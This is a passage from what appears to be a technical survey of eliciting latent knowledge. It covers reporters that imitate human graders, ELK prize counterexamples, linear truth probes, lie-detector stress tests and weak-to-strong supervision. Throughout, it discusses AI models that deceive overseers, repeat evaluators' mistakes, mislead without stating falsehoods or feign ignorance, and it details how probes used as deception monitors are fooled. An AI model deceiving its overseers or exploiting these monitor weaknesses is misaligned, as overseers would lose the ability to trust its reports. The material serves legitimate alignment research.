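The proof uses what Friedl and colleagues call goal-environment ambiguity. A training environment is ambiguous between two goals if the same policies are optimal for both on every training distribution. Here, one goal rewards the agent for giving the most probable value of Y, and the other rewards it for matching E. The environment is ambiguous between them because the evaluator is always right in training. An agent that perfectly pursues the matching goal on every distribution is therefore also optimal for the truth goal in training, so the method could produce it. On a distribution where the evaluator errs, this agent repeats the errors, even though it has the information to answer correctly. Friedl and colleagues prove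 a general lemma for any two goals that agree throughout training and differ later, and apply it to honesty.

Theorem 5.2 follows almost directly from its assumption of indifference, which is that a method could produce any agent with perfect marks. The simulator gets perfect marks, so the method could produce the simulator. The theorem also gives no probability, so "may" could mean half the time or once in a billion training runs. It rules out certainty for a class of methods, so it is mainly useful as a guide to what a successful method would need.

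One option is to use a training method that is not indifferent. Gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, starts from a pre-trained network and changes the weights a little at a time, so it reaches some of the networks that fit the labels much more readily than others. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which networks fitted simpler functions earlier in training. If honest reporting is the simpler function, ordinary training might find it without special precautions. Indifference depends on what the developers know, so the theorem would no longer apply if they had good evidence that their method favours honest reporters.

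The other option is for developers to also look at how the reporter arrives at its answers, and penalise the kinds of computation that a simulator would need. The impossibility result covers only feedback on an agent's answers.

### Penalties for the simulator

Christiano and colleagues examined several such penalties through a game in which one side proposes a training method and the other tries to describe a possible world where that method produces a simulator. Any coherent description defeats the proposal, even if that world is unlikely. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center invited the public to play. *ELK prize results* (ELK is short for "eliciting latent knowledge") reports 197 proposals and $274,000 in awards, including 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. It groups the proposals by the counterexamples that defeated them.

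The simplest idea is to penalise complexity. A human simulator must contain a whole model of how people reason, whereas a translator needs only a dictionary from the predictor's variables to ours. If the labels are perfect, the penalty selects the simpler reporter. But the dictionary may grow with the predictor, while the simulator's size depends only on the person. If the predictor represents the room as atoms, or as the fields physicists use to describe atoms, working out how many people are in the room takes a lot of translation. Once the dictionary is longer than the model of the person, the penalty favours the human simulator.

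A penalty on *computation time* looks more promising. The simulator has to work out what a person would conclude, while the translator can reuse the predictor's existing calculation of where the diamond is, so the penalty should favour the translator. The penalty fails if the training questions are easy for the simulated person, because the simulator then needs only a small, fixed amount of work, while a translator might have to read many of the predictor's 10 trillion variables. Harder questions help only if the translator can answer them, and both reporters may fail on an encrypted message, for instance. Christiano and colleagues thought that a clever choice of training questions might still give the translator a large enough advantage, but left this open.

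A third penalty is for depending on what people would see. The predictor computes its video last, after it has worked out what happens in the room. The simulator needs the video and the translator does not, so developers could penalize the reporter for using results from late in the computation. In the counterexample, a robber rigs the camera first and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is rigged, it is certain that the owner will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet certain whether the robber will take it. A reporter could answer "safe" as soon as it can establish either that the diamond is safe or that the owner will think so. It can stop earlier than a reporter that waits to establish whether the diamond is safe, so it receives a smaller penalty.

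Many contestants proposed variations on this. Some wanted to limit how many activations the reporter could use. Others wanted to train another network to reconstruct the video from those activations, and penalise the reporter if that network succeeded. The Alignment Research Center replied that predicting what a person will believe may take fewer activations than finding out what is true, so the same kind of counterexample applies.

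One of the more ingenious entries relied on continuity. Suppose a robber puts a screen in front of the camera, taking one second the first time, then half a second, then a quarter, until on the tenth attempt the screen goes up between two frames and nobody can see it happen. The real events hardly differ between the ninth and tenth attempts, so a translator's answers hardly change, but the simulator's answers switch abruptly from "stolen" to "safe". Developers could therefore penalise abrupt switches between similar states of the predictor. However, similar activations need not represent similar events. If the predictor stores its knowledge as sentences, inserting "not" barely alters a sentence but greatly changes what it describes, and then it is the honest translator whose answers switch abruptly.

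Another proposal is to train a reporter for a simple predictor, where translation is easy, and update it in small steps as the predictor grows. Many machine learning researchers hope something close to this will happen anyway. At each step, keeping the reporter honest might take less change than replacing it with a simulator. The counterexample is a predictor that acquires a fundamentally new way of predicting alongside the old one. The reporter now needs a separate method of translating the new part, and it may be simpler to add a simulator for that part instead. The reporter would then be honest about whatever the model understands in the old way and give human opinion on the rest. This seems especially awkward because people's checks would mostly cover what the model understood first.

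These counterexamples are weaker evidence than their number suggests. Most of them assume that simulating a person is much simpler or faster than translating, and nobody has shown that this is true of any real model. A penalty that fails in a counterexample may still work well in practice. Christiano gave about even odds that some solution works even in the worst case. But developers who relied on one of these penalties would need another way to find out whether it had worked, since both reporters could still answer all the easy questions correctly.

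### Better graders

Developers could also try to change whom the simulator would imitate. In the vault, a trusted person could operate the machinery, try to fool the people watching, and then supply the labels, since she knows what she did. Engineers do the same when they plant backdoors in the training programs. A reporter that imitates an ordinary reviewer gives wrong answers about the well-hidden backdoors and gets a lower training score.

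Christiano and colleagues reply that this only replaces the simulated reviewer with a better one. Suppose people could think of 100 ways to attack a camera. The operator thinks of three and uses one, while an observer checks for three others and finds nothing. A reporter that simulates someone who checks for all 100 will match every label, but it will still miss an attack based on physics that no person understands. This would be an improvement for the backdoor, because some engineer could presumably have thought of many dangerous backdoors, but the proposal was also supposed to cover attacks that no person could think of.

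Several contestants suggested training the model on labels from a series of increasingly careful graders, H(1), H(2), and so on, and telling it which grader had supplied each label. After training, developers would ask the model for a perfect grader's verdict. The Alignment Research Center objected that the model would probably learn the process that produces the verdict of each grader H(n). If that process could never have produced a perfect grader's verdict, it is unclear what the model would do when asked for one.

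Harris and colleagues tried a version of this. They gave a model with 7 billion parameters a one-digit addition problem and a user's answer, and asked whether the answer was right. Rejecting a wrong answer always earned a reward of 1, while agreeing with one earned a reward drawn from between 0.5 and 1.5. The prompt described how suggestible the grader was, and this description matched the reward for wrongly agreeing. After training, they told the model that the grader was not suggestible at all. It then agreed with wrong answers 21.6% of the time, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without the descriptions. Three of the nine training runs did not produce this improvement. Shuffling the descriptions so that they no longer matched the rewards removed the benefit, so the model had evidently learned to use the descriptions of the grader.

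A perfect grader of addition is only a small step from the graders used in training. Whenever s was below 1, those graders already rewarded the truthful answer more. The developers also knew exactly what was wrong with their graders and could describe it. For the million lines, they would have to ask for a grader free of faults that nobody has identified.

### Whether truth is simpler than imitation

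Even a method that ruled out every simulator might not produce the right translator. A translator needs a dictionary from English to the predictor's internal states, and the labels are the only evidence for what the dictionary should contain. That evidence is weak, because Gödel's completeness theorem implies that any consistent set of sentences in standard logic is true under some interpretation, which can be built from something as irrelevant as the whole numbers. A reporter might likewise interpret the predictor's activations in whatever way makes the teacher's answers true, with "diamond" referring to something unrelated to diamonds.

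Suppose a probe takes a weighted sum of the 4,096 activations that each statement produces. With 1,000 statements, some choice of weights will fit any set of labels, even labels assigned by tossing coins, unless the activations are arranged in a special way. A perfect training score is therefore no evidence that the probe has found truth.

Testing on new statements screens out accidental interpretations. An interpretation unrelated to the subject would match 100 new labels with probability 1 in 2¹⁰⁰. But people also supply the new labels, so the test cannot detect a systematic misreading, such as taking "true" to mean "a competent engineer would agree". This leaves the same rival interpretations as before, and the question is which of them training would reach first.

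Decoding the truth may not be simpler than imitating the grader, as one might hope. *Eliciting latent knowledge* makes imitation look complex because it mostly discusses simulators that have to carry a model of human reasoning. But a model trained on human writing already predicts what people will say. *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* starts from such a model and compares the two policies by how many bits it takes to specify each. An honest policy has to specify a full map from the model's internal language to English. The imitating policy only has to look for an internal conclusion of the form "the human gives this answer to this question", and can treat the question as a string of characters without understanding it. By this measure imitation is simpler, even without a gigantic predictor.

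The comparison changes if the model needs the map for other reasons, as it does if Burns's argument from the last section is right. The honest reporter then only has to point to the feature that already represents truth. Suppose the model has a million features that behave roughly like truth. Since 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million, 20 bits can pick out any one of them. Picking out the feature for what people would say also takes 20 bits, so neither reporter is much simpler than the other.

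In principle, 20 well-chosen questions with correct answers could single out truth, with each answer eliminating half of the remaining candidates. But to separate truth from human opinion, at least one question must be one that people get wrong, and the developers must know the right answer to it. The 20 predictable mistakes in the earlier example add 141 bits to the translator's description, far more than any difference in simplicity between the two features. If the labels have no such mistakes, what the translator learns may depend on which feature is more salient, meaning which one shows more strongly in the activations. Developers can't determine that by reasoning about description lengths.

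The alternative is to test this by training real models. *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* proposes doing so with questions that the trainers treat as uncheckable. It argues that if models learned to give convincing nonsense on those questions instead of honest answers, this would be a real challenge to the most optimistic views about alignment.

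## Reading truth from a model's activations with labelled statements

Training a model to report the truth does not show which truth-like feature it has learned to report. Researchers can instead leave the model's weights unchanged, record its activations and fit a probe to them. This avoids relying on what training has taught the model to write, such as the opinion of a competent reviewer. Because people still supply the labels, a probe can learn the wrong feature, just as a fine-tuned model can. But a probe is much simpler than a model, and when it fails, researchers can often work out what it was tracking.

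### From labelled statements to a direction

The method starts with statements that everyone agrees are true or false, about half of them true. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) used 6,084 statements about animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, inventions and scientific facts. True statements, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya", are labelled 1, and false ones, such as "The hyena has a freshwater habitat", are labelled 0.

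The researcher runs each statement through the model and records the activations at one layer, at the last word or full stop. Information in these models flows only forwards through a text, so activations at earlier words can't reflect how the statement ends.

Results also depend on which layer the activations come from. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) picked the layer where the gap between true and false statements was largest relative to the scatter within each group. In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, this layer was about two-fifths of the way through the network. In the older Llama-2-7B, no layer clearly separated true from false statements, except for statements about Spanish vocabulary.

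Each statement has now become a list of a few thousand numbers, x, with a label, y. Logistic regression, the most common kind of probe, gives the statement the probability

p(x) = σ(w · x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The term w · x multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results, and σ squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. We fit the probe by choosing w and b to minimize the average cross-entropy penalty on the labels. The weights w define a direction in the space of activations, and the probe classifies a statement as true if its activations lie far enough along that direction.

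A simpler probe needs no fitting. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, take the average activations of the true statements, μ⁺, and of the false ones, μ⁻, and use the difference:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻, p(x) = σ(θ · x),

with all activations measured from their overall average.

These two probes can point in different directions. Suppose truth moves the activations by (1, 0) and falsehood by (−1, 0), while a second feature, such as whether the city in the statement is famous, moves them by (2, 2) for famous cities and (−2, −2) for obscure ones. True statements then lie at (3, 2) and (−1, −2), and false ones at (1, 2) and (−3, −2). The difference of means is (2, 0), which is the direction of truth, but it classifies poorly because true statements about obscure cities score −2 and false statements about famous ones score 2. Logistic regression instead moves towards (1, −1), which is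 not the direction of truth but classifies all four points correctly because the second feature cancels out.

Marks and Tegmark recover the lost accuracy with a correction, p(x) = σ(θᵀ Σ⁻¹ x), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, measured around the separate averages for true and false statements. Σ describes how the activations vary for reasons other than truth. They apply the correction only when the test statements come from the same dataset as the training statements, since activations from other datasets may vary differently.

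A probe with thousands of weights can fit almost any labels on a small training set, so Bao and colleagues checked whether probes could separate true from false statements without relying on anything the model had learned. They replaced the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random numbers and fitted four kinds of probe to statements about animals. They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On held-out statements, the AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.58. With the model's real weights, all four probes reached 1.0. The model had therefore learned something in pre-training that separates these statements, although this doesn't establish that it was truth.

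### Why early probes failed on negated statements

Azaria and Mitchell used small neural networks as probes, rather than linear classifiers. According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), they fitted the probes at five layers of two models, OPT-6.7b and Llama 2-7b, each time training on five topics and testing on the sixth. A probe that had learned only about cities should have done badly on animals. Azaria and Mitchell report average accuracies of 71% to 83%, depending on the model.

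Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt these probes for a larger model, LLaMA 30b, and got similar accuracy at the last layer, with 83% on scientific facts and 72% on companies. They then negated the statements, changing "The earth orbits the sun" to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", for example, and reversed the labels. Accuracy fell to 41% on the facts and 56% on the companies. At the two earlier layers they tried, it was between 37% and 46%. Random guessing would score about 50%, so on most of these tests the probes misclassified more than half of the statements.

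Suppose, for example, that only two of the model's activations matter. The first is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. The second is 1.5 if the statement mentions two things that belong together, such as Paris and France, and −1.5 if it doesn't.

| Statement | Activations | Score along (2, 3) | Score along (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | (1, 1.5) | 6.5 | 2 |
| Paris is in Japan (false) | (−1, −1.5) | −6.5 | −2 |
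| Paris is not in Japan (true) | (1, −1.5) | −2.5 | 2 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | (−1, 1.5) | 2.5 | −2 |

Among affirmative statements, truth and association always agree. A probe fitted to the top two rows points along their difference, (2, 3), and classifies both perfectly. But it gets every negated statement wrong. For example, "Paris is not in Japan" scores 2 × 1 + 3 × (−1.5) = −2.5, so the probe labels it false. If the training data include both affirmative and negated statements, the average true statement is (1, 0) and the average false one is (−1, 0), so the new probe points along (2, 0) and gets all four right.

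The probe fails because the activations encode association more strongly than truth. If they encode truth with strength a and association with strength b, a probe fitted to affirmative statements gives a true negated statement a score of 2(a² − b²). The score is negative, which marks the statement as false, only if b is larger than a. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the same training data would have produced a probe that handles negation correctly.

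Marks and Tegmark saw something like this within LLaMA-2-13B. In its early layers, true and false statements about cities separated along one direction, and their negations along the opposite one. Further on, the two directions were at right angles, and in later layers they lined up. The directions in the example change in the same way when *a* grows from nearly zero to well above *b*. Marks and Tegmark suggest that "close association" may be one of the features involved, and that models develop more general features, possibly including truth, as they get larger and as text passes through their layers.

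In real models, adding negated statements to the training data does not always fix the probe. When Levinstein and Herrmann added them, accuracy rose only to between 53% and 63%, even though the training data now included the affirmative version of every test statement. This may be partly because there were too few negated statements. In one of these tests, the training data combined 550 of them with about 16,000 statements that were nearly all affirmative. Levinstein and Herrmann expected more negated examples to produce better probes, but doubted that this would solve the general problem.

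Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, gave a fuller explanation. They found that true and false statements separate within a two-dimensional plane, which we can write as

x ≈ μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P.

Here μ is the average activation, τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. True statements lie on the same side along t_G whether or not they contain a "not", but affirmative and negated true statements lie on opposite sides along t_P. In the table, t_G is (1, 0) and t_P is (0, 1.5). Bürger and colleagues found the plane in four models with 7 to 13 billion parameters from three developers. A classifier built on it was right 94% of the time, both on factual statements and on lies that models told in more realistic scenarios.

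Bao and colleagues attribute the failures mostly to the models rather than the probes. They trained probes on affirmative statements alone and tested them on the negated versions, topic by topic. In Llama-2-7B the probes did no better than chance on any of six topics. They beat chance on four topics in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, on five in Llama-3.1-70B, and on all six in the version of Llama-3.1-70B trained to follow instructions. The kind of probe made little difference in the stronger models. In terms of the example, truth seems to become more salient relative to association as models improve. This is encouraging for reading truth from strong models, although the researchers counted even an AUROC just above 0.5 as beating chance.

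### Changing the answer by changing the activations

A probe can be accurate without reading anything that the model uses. Levinstein and Herrmann compare such a probe to an investor whose uncle is always wrong about share prices. The investor can make accurate forecasts by reversing his uncle's predictions, but the uncle doesn't believe those forecasts or act on them. To find out whether a model uses a direction, researchers have to change the activations and see what the model does.

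Marks and Tegmark first looked for where in the network to intervene. They gave a model two statements, each marked TRUE or FALSE, followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They then ran the same text with Toronto in place of Chicago, copied activations from this run into the original one, one position and layer at a time, and measured how far the answer moved towards TRUE. Copying had a large effect at the name of the city, at the end of the statement, and at the end of the text, where the model was about to answer. The activations at the end of the statement seemed most likely to hold a summary of whether it was true, so they used those for their probes.

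Next they took directions learned from one subject and applied them to another. In the main test, the model had to judge translations such as "The Spanish word 'fruta' means 'goat'". For false translations, they added the probe's direction to the activations, scaled so that it would turn the average false statement in the training data into the average true one, at least by the probe's own measure. For true translations, they subtracted it. They measured the effect on false statements as

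effect = (D* − D⁻) / (D⁺ − D⁻),

where D is the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE) in the model's answers: D⁺ for true statements, D⁻ for false ones, and D* for false ones after the change. An effect of 0 means that the change did nothing. At 1, the model calls false statements true as confidently as it does genuine ones. For example, if D⁻ is −0.8, D⁺ is 0.8 and the change raises the average for false statements to 0.56, the effect is 1.36/1.6, or 0.85.

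In LLaMA-2-13B, the difference-of-means direction learned from statements about cities and their negations had an effect of 0.85 on false translations and, by the corresponding measure, 0.97 on true ones. The logistic regression direction learned from the same data had effects of only 0.33 and 0.52, although it classified translations about equally well. This fits the example of the famous cities, in which logistic regression gained accuracy by moving its direction away from the direction of truth. The gap was smaller in the 70-billion-parameter model, where the effects were 0.81 and 0.95 for difference of means and 0.61 and 1.00 for logistic regression.

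So a direction learned from geography changes the model's answers about Spanish vocabulary, which is hard to explain if the probe had learned only about geography. But another result makes the experiment less conclusive. Marks and Tegmark also took a direction from text that makes no factual claims and ends in either the most likely next token or the hundredth most likely. A probe for likely text is generally poor at telling true statements from false ones, but in the 13-billion-parameter model its difference-of-means direction still had an effect of 0.70 on false translations and 0.54 on true ones. They suggest this may be because true translations are also much more likely text, with a correlation of 0.95 between truth and likelihood. An intervention can therefore show that the model uses a direction when it answers without showing that the direction represents truth.

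### Other wordings and other kinds of statement

To use a probe on the backdoor, an engineer would have to train it on simple statements and apply it to a very different one. Some results suggest this may be feasible. Marks and Tegmark trained probes only on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and the same comparisons with "smaller". In the two larger LLaMA-2 models, these probes were more than 95% accurate on Spanish translations. The best probes in their experiments were trained on both statements and their opposites. As in the negation example, this works better because features that agree with truth in one dataset and disagree with it in the other no longer help to predict the labels.

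Bao and colleagues then tested probes on more complicated statements. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on single claims did better than chance on two claims joined by "and" or "or", though "or" was harder for several topics. The probes also transferred to question answering, including questions in MMLU, a test of school and professional subjects. Showing the model some incorrectly answered questions beforehand hardly changed the results, which suggests that the probes were responding to the answer at hand rather than to the general reliability of the text. Probes trained on simple facts usually did better on MMLU than probes trained on MMLU itself.

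They then used one of these probes to filter the model's answers to trivia questions. Of all the answers, 55.3% were correct. The probe accepted 80.3% of them, and 64.1% of the accepted ones were correct. These figures imply that about four in five rejected answers were wrong, but also that the probe accepted nearly two-thirds of the wrong answers. An engineer could treat a low score for "this program contains no backdoor" as a reason to investigate, but a high score would provide little reassurance at this level of accuracy.

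Other researchers have found less agreement between tasks. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* claims that the directions separating correct from incorrect answers on different tasks are at right angles, so a probe trained on one task would be of little use on another. The findings may differ partly because the studies used different tasks. Simple facts about different subjects have more in common with each other than naming a capital city does with solving a mathematics problem.

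Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, changed the form of statements while preserving their meaning, for instance by adding typing errors. True and false statements became harder to separate in the model's activations as the wording became less like the model's training text. This is a problem for the uniformity that Herrmann and Levinstein require of a belief, and also for the backdoor, since no training text described this particular program.

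The text before a statement also affects where the statement falls along the truth direction. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) placed premises in front of statements, some affirmed and some negated. The statements' positions shifted with the premises, as they should if the model is drawing inferences from them, but irrelevant premises shifted them too. Somebody probing the model's view of the backdoor would have to choose which of the million lines of code, comments and earlier messages to put before the statement, and the result might depend on that choice.

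Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, deliberately made the distractions stronger. They trained a probe on Marks and Tegmark's number comparisons and used it to pick which of two solutions to a mathematics problem was correct. In some versions, the prompt mentioned a character who agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random. In others, one solution had extra punctuation or was in a different tense. The most salient of these features made the probe's choices worse, even though its training labels were correct and had nothing to do with characters or punctuation.

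A two-way probe places any text on its scale from true to false, including statements with no settled answer, such as "France is hexagonal", and statements the model knows nothing about. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, argue that existing probes rest on flawed assumptions. They propose a probe with more than two classes and a statistical method for controlling its errors. Such a probe would be useful for the vague and unanswerable statements that complicated the definition of honesty.

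### Truth, lies and text that resembles true text

A probe might track whether a statement is true, whether the speaker is lying, or how typical the text is of true text. Suppose the model writes "this program contains no backdoor". If it has overlooked a backdoor, the statement is false but the model isn't lying. If it wrongly believes there is a backdoor, it is lying even though the statement is true. People mostly write this sentence about programs without backdoors, so it resembles true text whether or not this program has one. Labelled statements about cities don't distinguish these properties well, because a model that knows its geography and states it honestly will produce text that is true, sincere and typical.

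A probe for lies would still be useful to the engineer. If it flagged the model's assurance as a lie, that would suggest the model believes there is a backdoor. However, a model can mislead people without saying anything false. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) tested three models and found that some could do this reliably. A model that has found a backdoor might truthfully reply that the program passes all its tests, which would leave the probe no lie to detect. The engineer would need to put the statement about the backdoor to the model directly.

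Conversely, the same words can be a lie on one occasion and honest on another. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) studied models that claimed not to know the answers to hazardous questions. For Llama-3.3-70B, 125 of the 139 lies in this dataset were denials of knowledge, so flagging every denial as a lie gave an AUROC of 0.92 without using any activations. They then kept only the replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer", of which 78 were lies and 112 were honest. On these replies, directions derived from the model playing honest and deceptive characters no longer did better than random directions for this model, because they had mainly been tracking the wording.

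Al Zami and colleagues had more success with a direction for knowledge. They asked the model 60 questions it could answer and 60 that nobody could, wrote the same denials into its replies to both sets, and took the difference between the two sets' average activations. The resulting direction separated lies from identically worded honest denials in two of four models, and narrowly in a third. The method requires researchers to know which questions the model can answer, which is easy for general knowledge but much harder for the backdoor.

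Of the things a probe might detect instead of truth, the probability of the text is the most troublesome, because language models first learn to predict text. In LLaMA-2-70B, Marks and Tegmark found a correlation of 0.85 between truth and the probability of the text for affirmative statements about cities. For negated statements it was −0.63, since the model gives the highest probability to "France" among countries after "The city of Paris is not in". Their truth probes remained accurate on such statements, while probes for likely text did worse than chance, so the truth probes were tracking more than probability. But Cheang, Chan and colleagues argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that when a model gets a fact wrong because of a misleading association in its training data, its internal processing resembles that of recalling a real fact. If so, a probe for confident recall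 would label the error as true.

Role-play lets us tell these possibilities apart. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (September 2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues tested eight earlier probes on falsehoods that models produced while playing characters such as a flat-earther, an astrologer and a medieval physician. They defined truth by what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant, and kept only questions where that answer is correct. The dataset contains 8,916 responses from three models playing 15 characters.

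If the true answers come from the ordinary assistant and the false ones from the characters, a probe can tell them apart by detecting the instruction to play a character. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore ran a second version in which a true and a false answer followed the same instruction. For example, the model playing a flat-earther might write that the Earth is flat, and the researchers would insert an alternative answer that it is round.

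They also built three tests in which truth conflicts with something that usually accompanies it. The first showed the model a game that awards points for wrong answers, to make false answers more likely. The second had the model play Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13 but need not say so, to separate truth from a character's beliefs. The third asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, to separate truth from obedience, and compared "(13)", which is correct but breaks the format, with "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B. The eight earlier probes take up nine rows because one appears in two versions.

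| What the probe trained on | Different instructions | Same instruction | Likelihood test | Belief test | Obedience test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false facts as plain text | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same facts as replies in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Facts after "be honest" or "be untruthful" | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Facts after "be honest" or "be dishonest" | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
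| Characters with a reason to be honest or deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Answers to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| Answers to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
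| New probe: facts, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Most of the earlier probes looked good when the instructions differed. With the same instruction, three of them fell below 0.5, so they tended to rate the characters' falsehoods as truer than the facts. They did even worse on the obedience test, where all but one usually scored "[11]" above "(13)". The exception seems to have its direction reversed, since it failed badly elsewhere. More training data of the usual kind didn't help. The probe with an AUROC of 0.032 was trained on the largest set, almost 130,000 responses.

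Confusing truth with obedience would be a serious weakness for a probe in practice. A company might instruct its model to end every code review with an assurance that the program is safe. When the program is unsafe, the model can obey only by giving a false assurance, and the probe would rate that assurance as more likely to be true than an honest warning.

Von Klinski and colleagues' remedy works in the same way as adding negated statements. They trained the probe on the usual facts and their negations, plus questions such as whether oxygen has the symbol O, with an order to answer "No" whatever the question. They labelled "Yes" as true, so obedience and likelihood both favoured the wrong answer during training. The probe's perfect result on tests of obedience and likelihood is therefore unsurprising. Its score of 0.976 on the characters is better evidence, because it had not trained on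 any of them. In both other models, it averaged at least 0.900 across the characters. It was weakest on fictional ones, scoring 0.892 for a wizard from the world of Harry Potter.

The researchers could include these counterexamples because they knew which features to suspect. One of their results suggests that other features can also mislead a probe. In Google's Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three special tests but scored only 0.171 on the characters when both answers followed the same instruction.

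Probes, even the new one, might also be tracking what well-informed people believe rather than what is true. The new probe's test questions cover topics such as the shape of the Earth, the Moon landings and the cause of cholera, on which expert opinion agrees with the facts. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their simple statements can't separate truth from what people commonly believe, and Bao and colleagues think their probes probably capture the overlap between the two.

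## Where labels come from when people cannot check the statement

The probes in the last section learned from statements about undisputed facts, such as which country Tripoli is in. People most need a strong model to judge harder statements. For example, no engineer can read a million lines of code and confidently label "this program contains no backdoor" as true or false. Developers could collect people's best guesses and accept that some labels will be wrong, or they could label only the statements people can check and rely on the model to apply the same standard to the rest. Researchers have tried both approaches on questions whose answers they knew.

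### Random and systematic mistakes

Suppose a tired engineer labels short programs and gets one in five wrong at random. A model that can tell different kinds of backdoor apart can overcome these errors, because most of the labels for each kind are usually still right. If five programs contain the same kind of backdoor, there is about a 6% chance that most of their labels are wrong. With 25 programs, the chance is about 0.04%.

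Training with the cross-entropy penalty does this averaging automatically. If every label has the same probability ε of being wrong, the model gets the lowest average penalty by giving true statements a probability of 1 − ε and false ones a probability of ε. As long as ε is below ½, true statements still get a probability above ½ and false ones below ½, so with enough data, random errors make the model less confident but no less accurate.

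Averaging labels does not remove systematic mistakes, which are the learnable kind in Friedl and colleagues' theorem. If an engineer never notices backdoors that open on a particular date, the engineer labels every program with such a backdoor "clean", and averaging those labels still gives the wrong answer.

People's mistakes on hard statements are probably mostly systematic. Reviewers have similar training and use similar tools, and anyone hiding a backdoor will put it where reviewers tend not to look.

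### Weak models supervising strong ones

Burns and colleagues studied what a strong model learns from such labels by letting a small language model stand in for people. Each experiment had three steps:

1. Fine-tune a small base model on correct labels, then have it label new examples. This is the weak supervisor.
2. Fine-tune a much larger base model on the weak supervisor's labels.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels, to find out how well it could have done.

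They measured success by the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak),

where the three terms are the scores of the models from steps 2, 1 and 3. In a side experiment on recognising images, for example, an old image classifier called AlexNet was the weak supervisor and was right 56.6% of the time. A classifier built on a stronger vision model reached 74.9% with correct labels and 64.2% with AlexNet's labels. The PGR was therefore (64.2 − 56.6) / (74.9 − 56.6) = 7.6/18.3, or about 0.42.

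The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which had about ten million times the pre-training compute of the smallest.

| Task | PGR with plain fine-tuning | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets, recast as yes-or-no questions | Over 20% even for very large gaps between the models, and often over 50% for the largest strong models | An added "confidence loss", which raised the median from about 25% to nearly 80% for the largest gap |
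| Finding the best move in chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, over 40% for some small gaps | Passing the labels up through models of intermediate size |
| Predicting which chatbot response people prefer | About 10%, and almost never over 20% | First training the strong model to predict the text of the responses, which added roughly 10 to 20 points |

Strong models nearly always did better than their supervisors. But the results were weakest for predicting people's preferences, which is what reward models do and so the task closest to what developers would need. In chess, larger strong models recovered less of the gap. The language datasets gave the best results, but Burns and colleagues warn that these results may be too optimistic, because the models had probably seen similar questions and answers in pre-training. Knowledge that no one has written down might be harder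 to elicit. The image experiment is some evidence against this worry, since the stronger vision model had seen no labels in pre-training.

The confidence loss lets the strong model disagree with its supervisor. For a strong model that gives a statement probability f, and a weak label w, the penalty is

(1 − α) · CE(f, w) + α · CE(f, f̂),

where CE is cross-entropy and f̂ is the strong model's own answer, rounded to 0 or 1. This is equivalent to training on the blended label (1 − α)w + αf̂. Suppose the supervisor gives a statement a probability of 0.2, the strong model leans towards "true", and α is 0.75, the highest value used. The blended label is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.8, so training now pushes the strong model towards its own answer. Burns and colleagues raised α gradually from zero, which gives the weak labels time to establish what the task is.

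They also set the cut-off for rounding so that half the examples in each batch counted as true. This was right for their balanced datasets, but nobody knows what proportion of real programs contain backdoors. A more basic limitation is that the formula rewards confidence in any answer. If the most salient feature in the strong model is what a reviewer would say, the confidence loss could strengthen that feature instead of the one that tracks truth.

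Fine-tuning a model on weak labels can also make a later probe more accurate. On a subset of the language tasks, probes fitted to the strong model's activations with correct labels averaged 72% accuracy, while fine-tuning the model on correct labels gave 82%. When Burns and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on weak labels and then fitted a probe with correct ones, accuracy was 78%. Training on weak labels had made the right answer easier to read from the activations. Developers might therefore fine-tune on many cheap labels first and save their few reliable ones for the probe.

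### When the mistakes are easy to imitate

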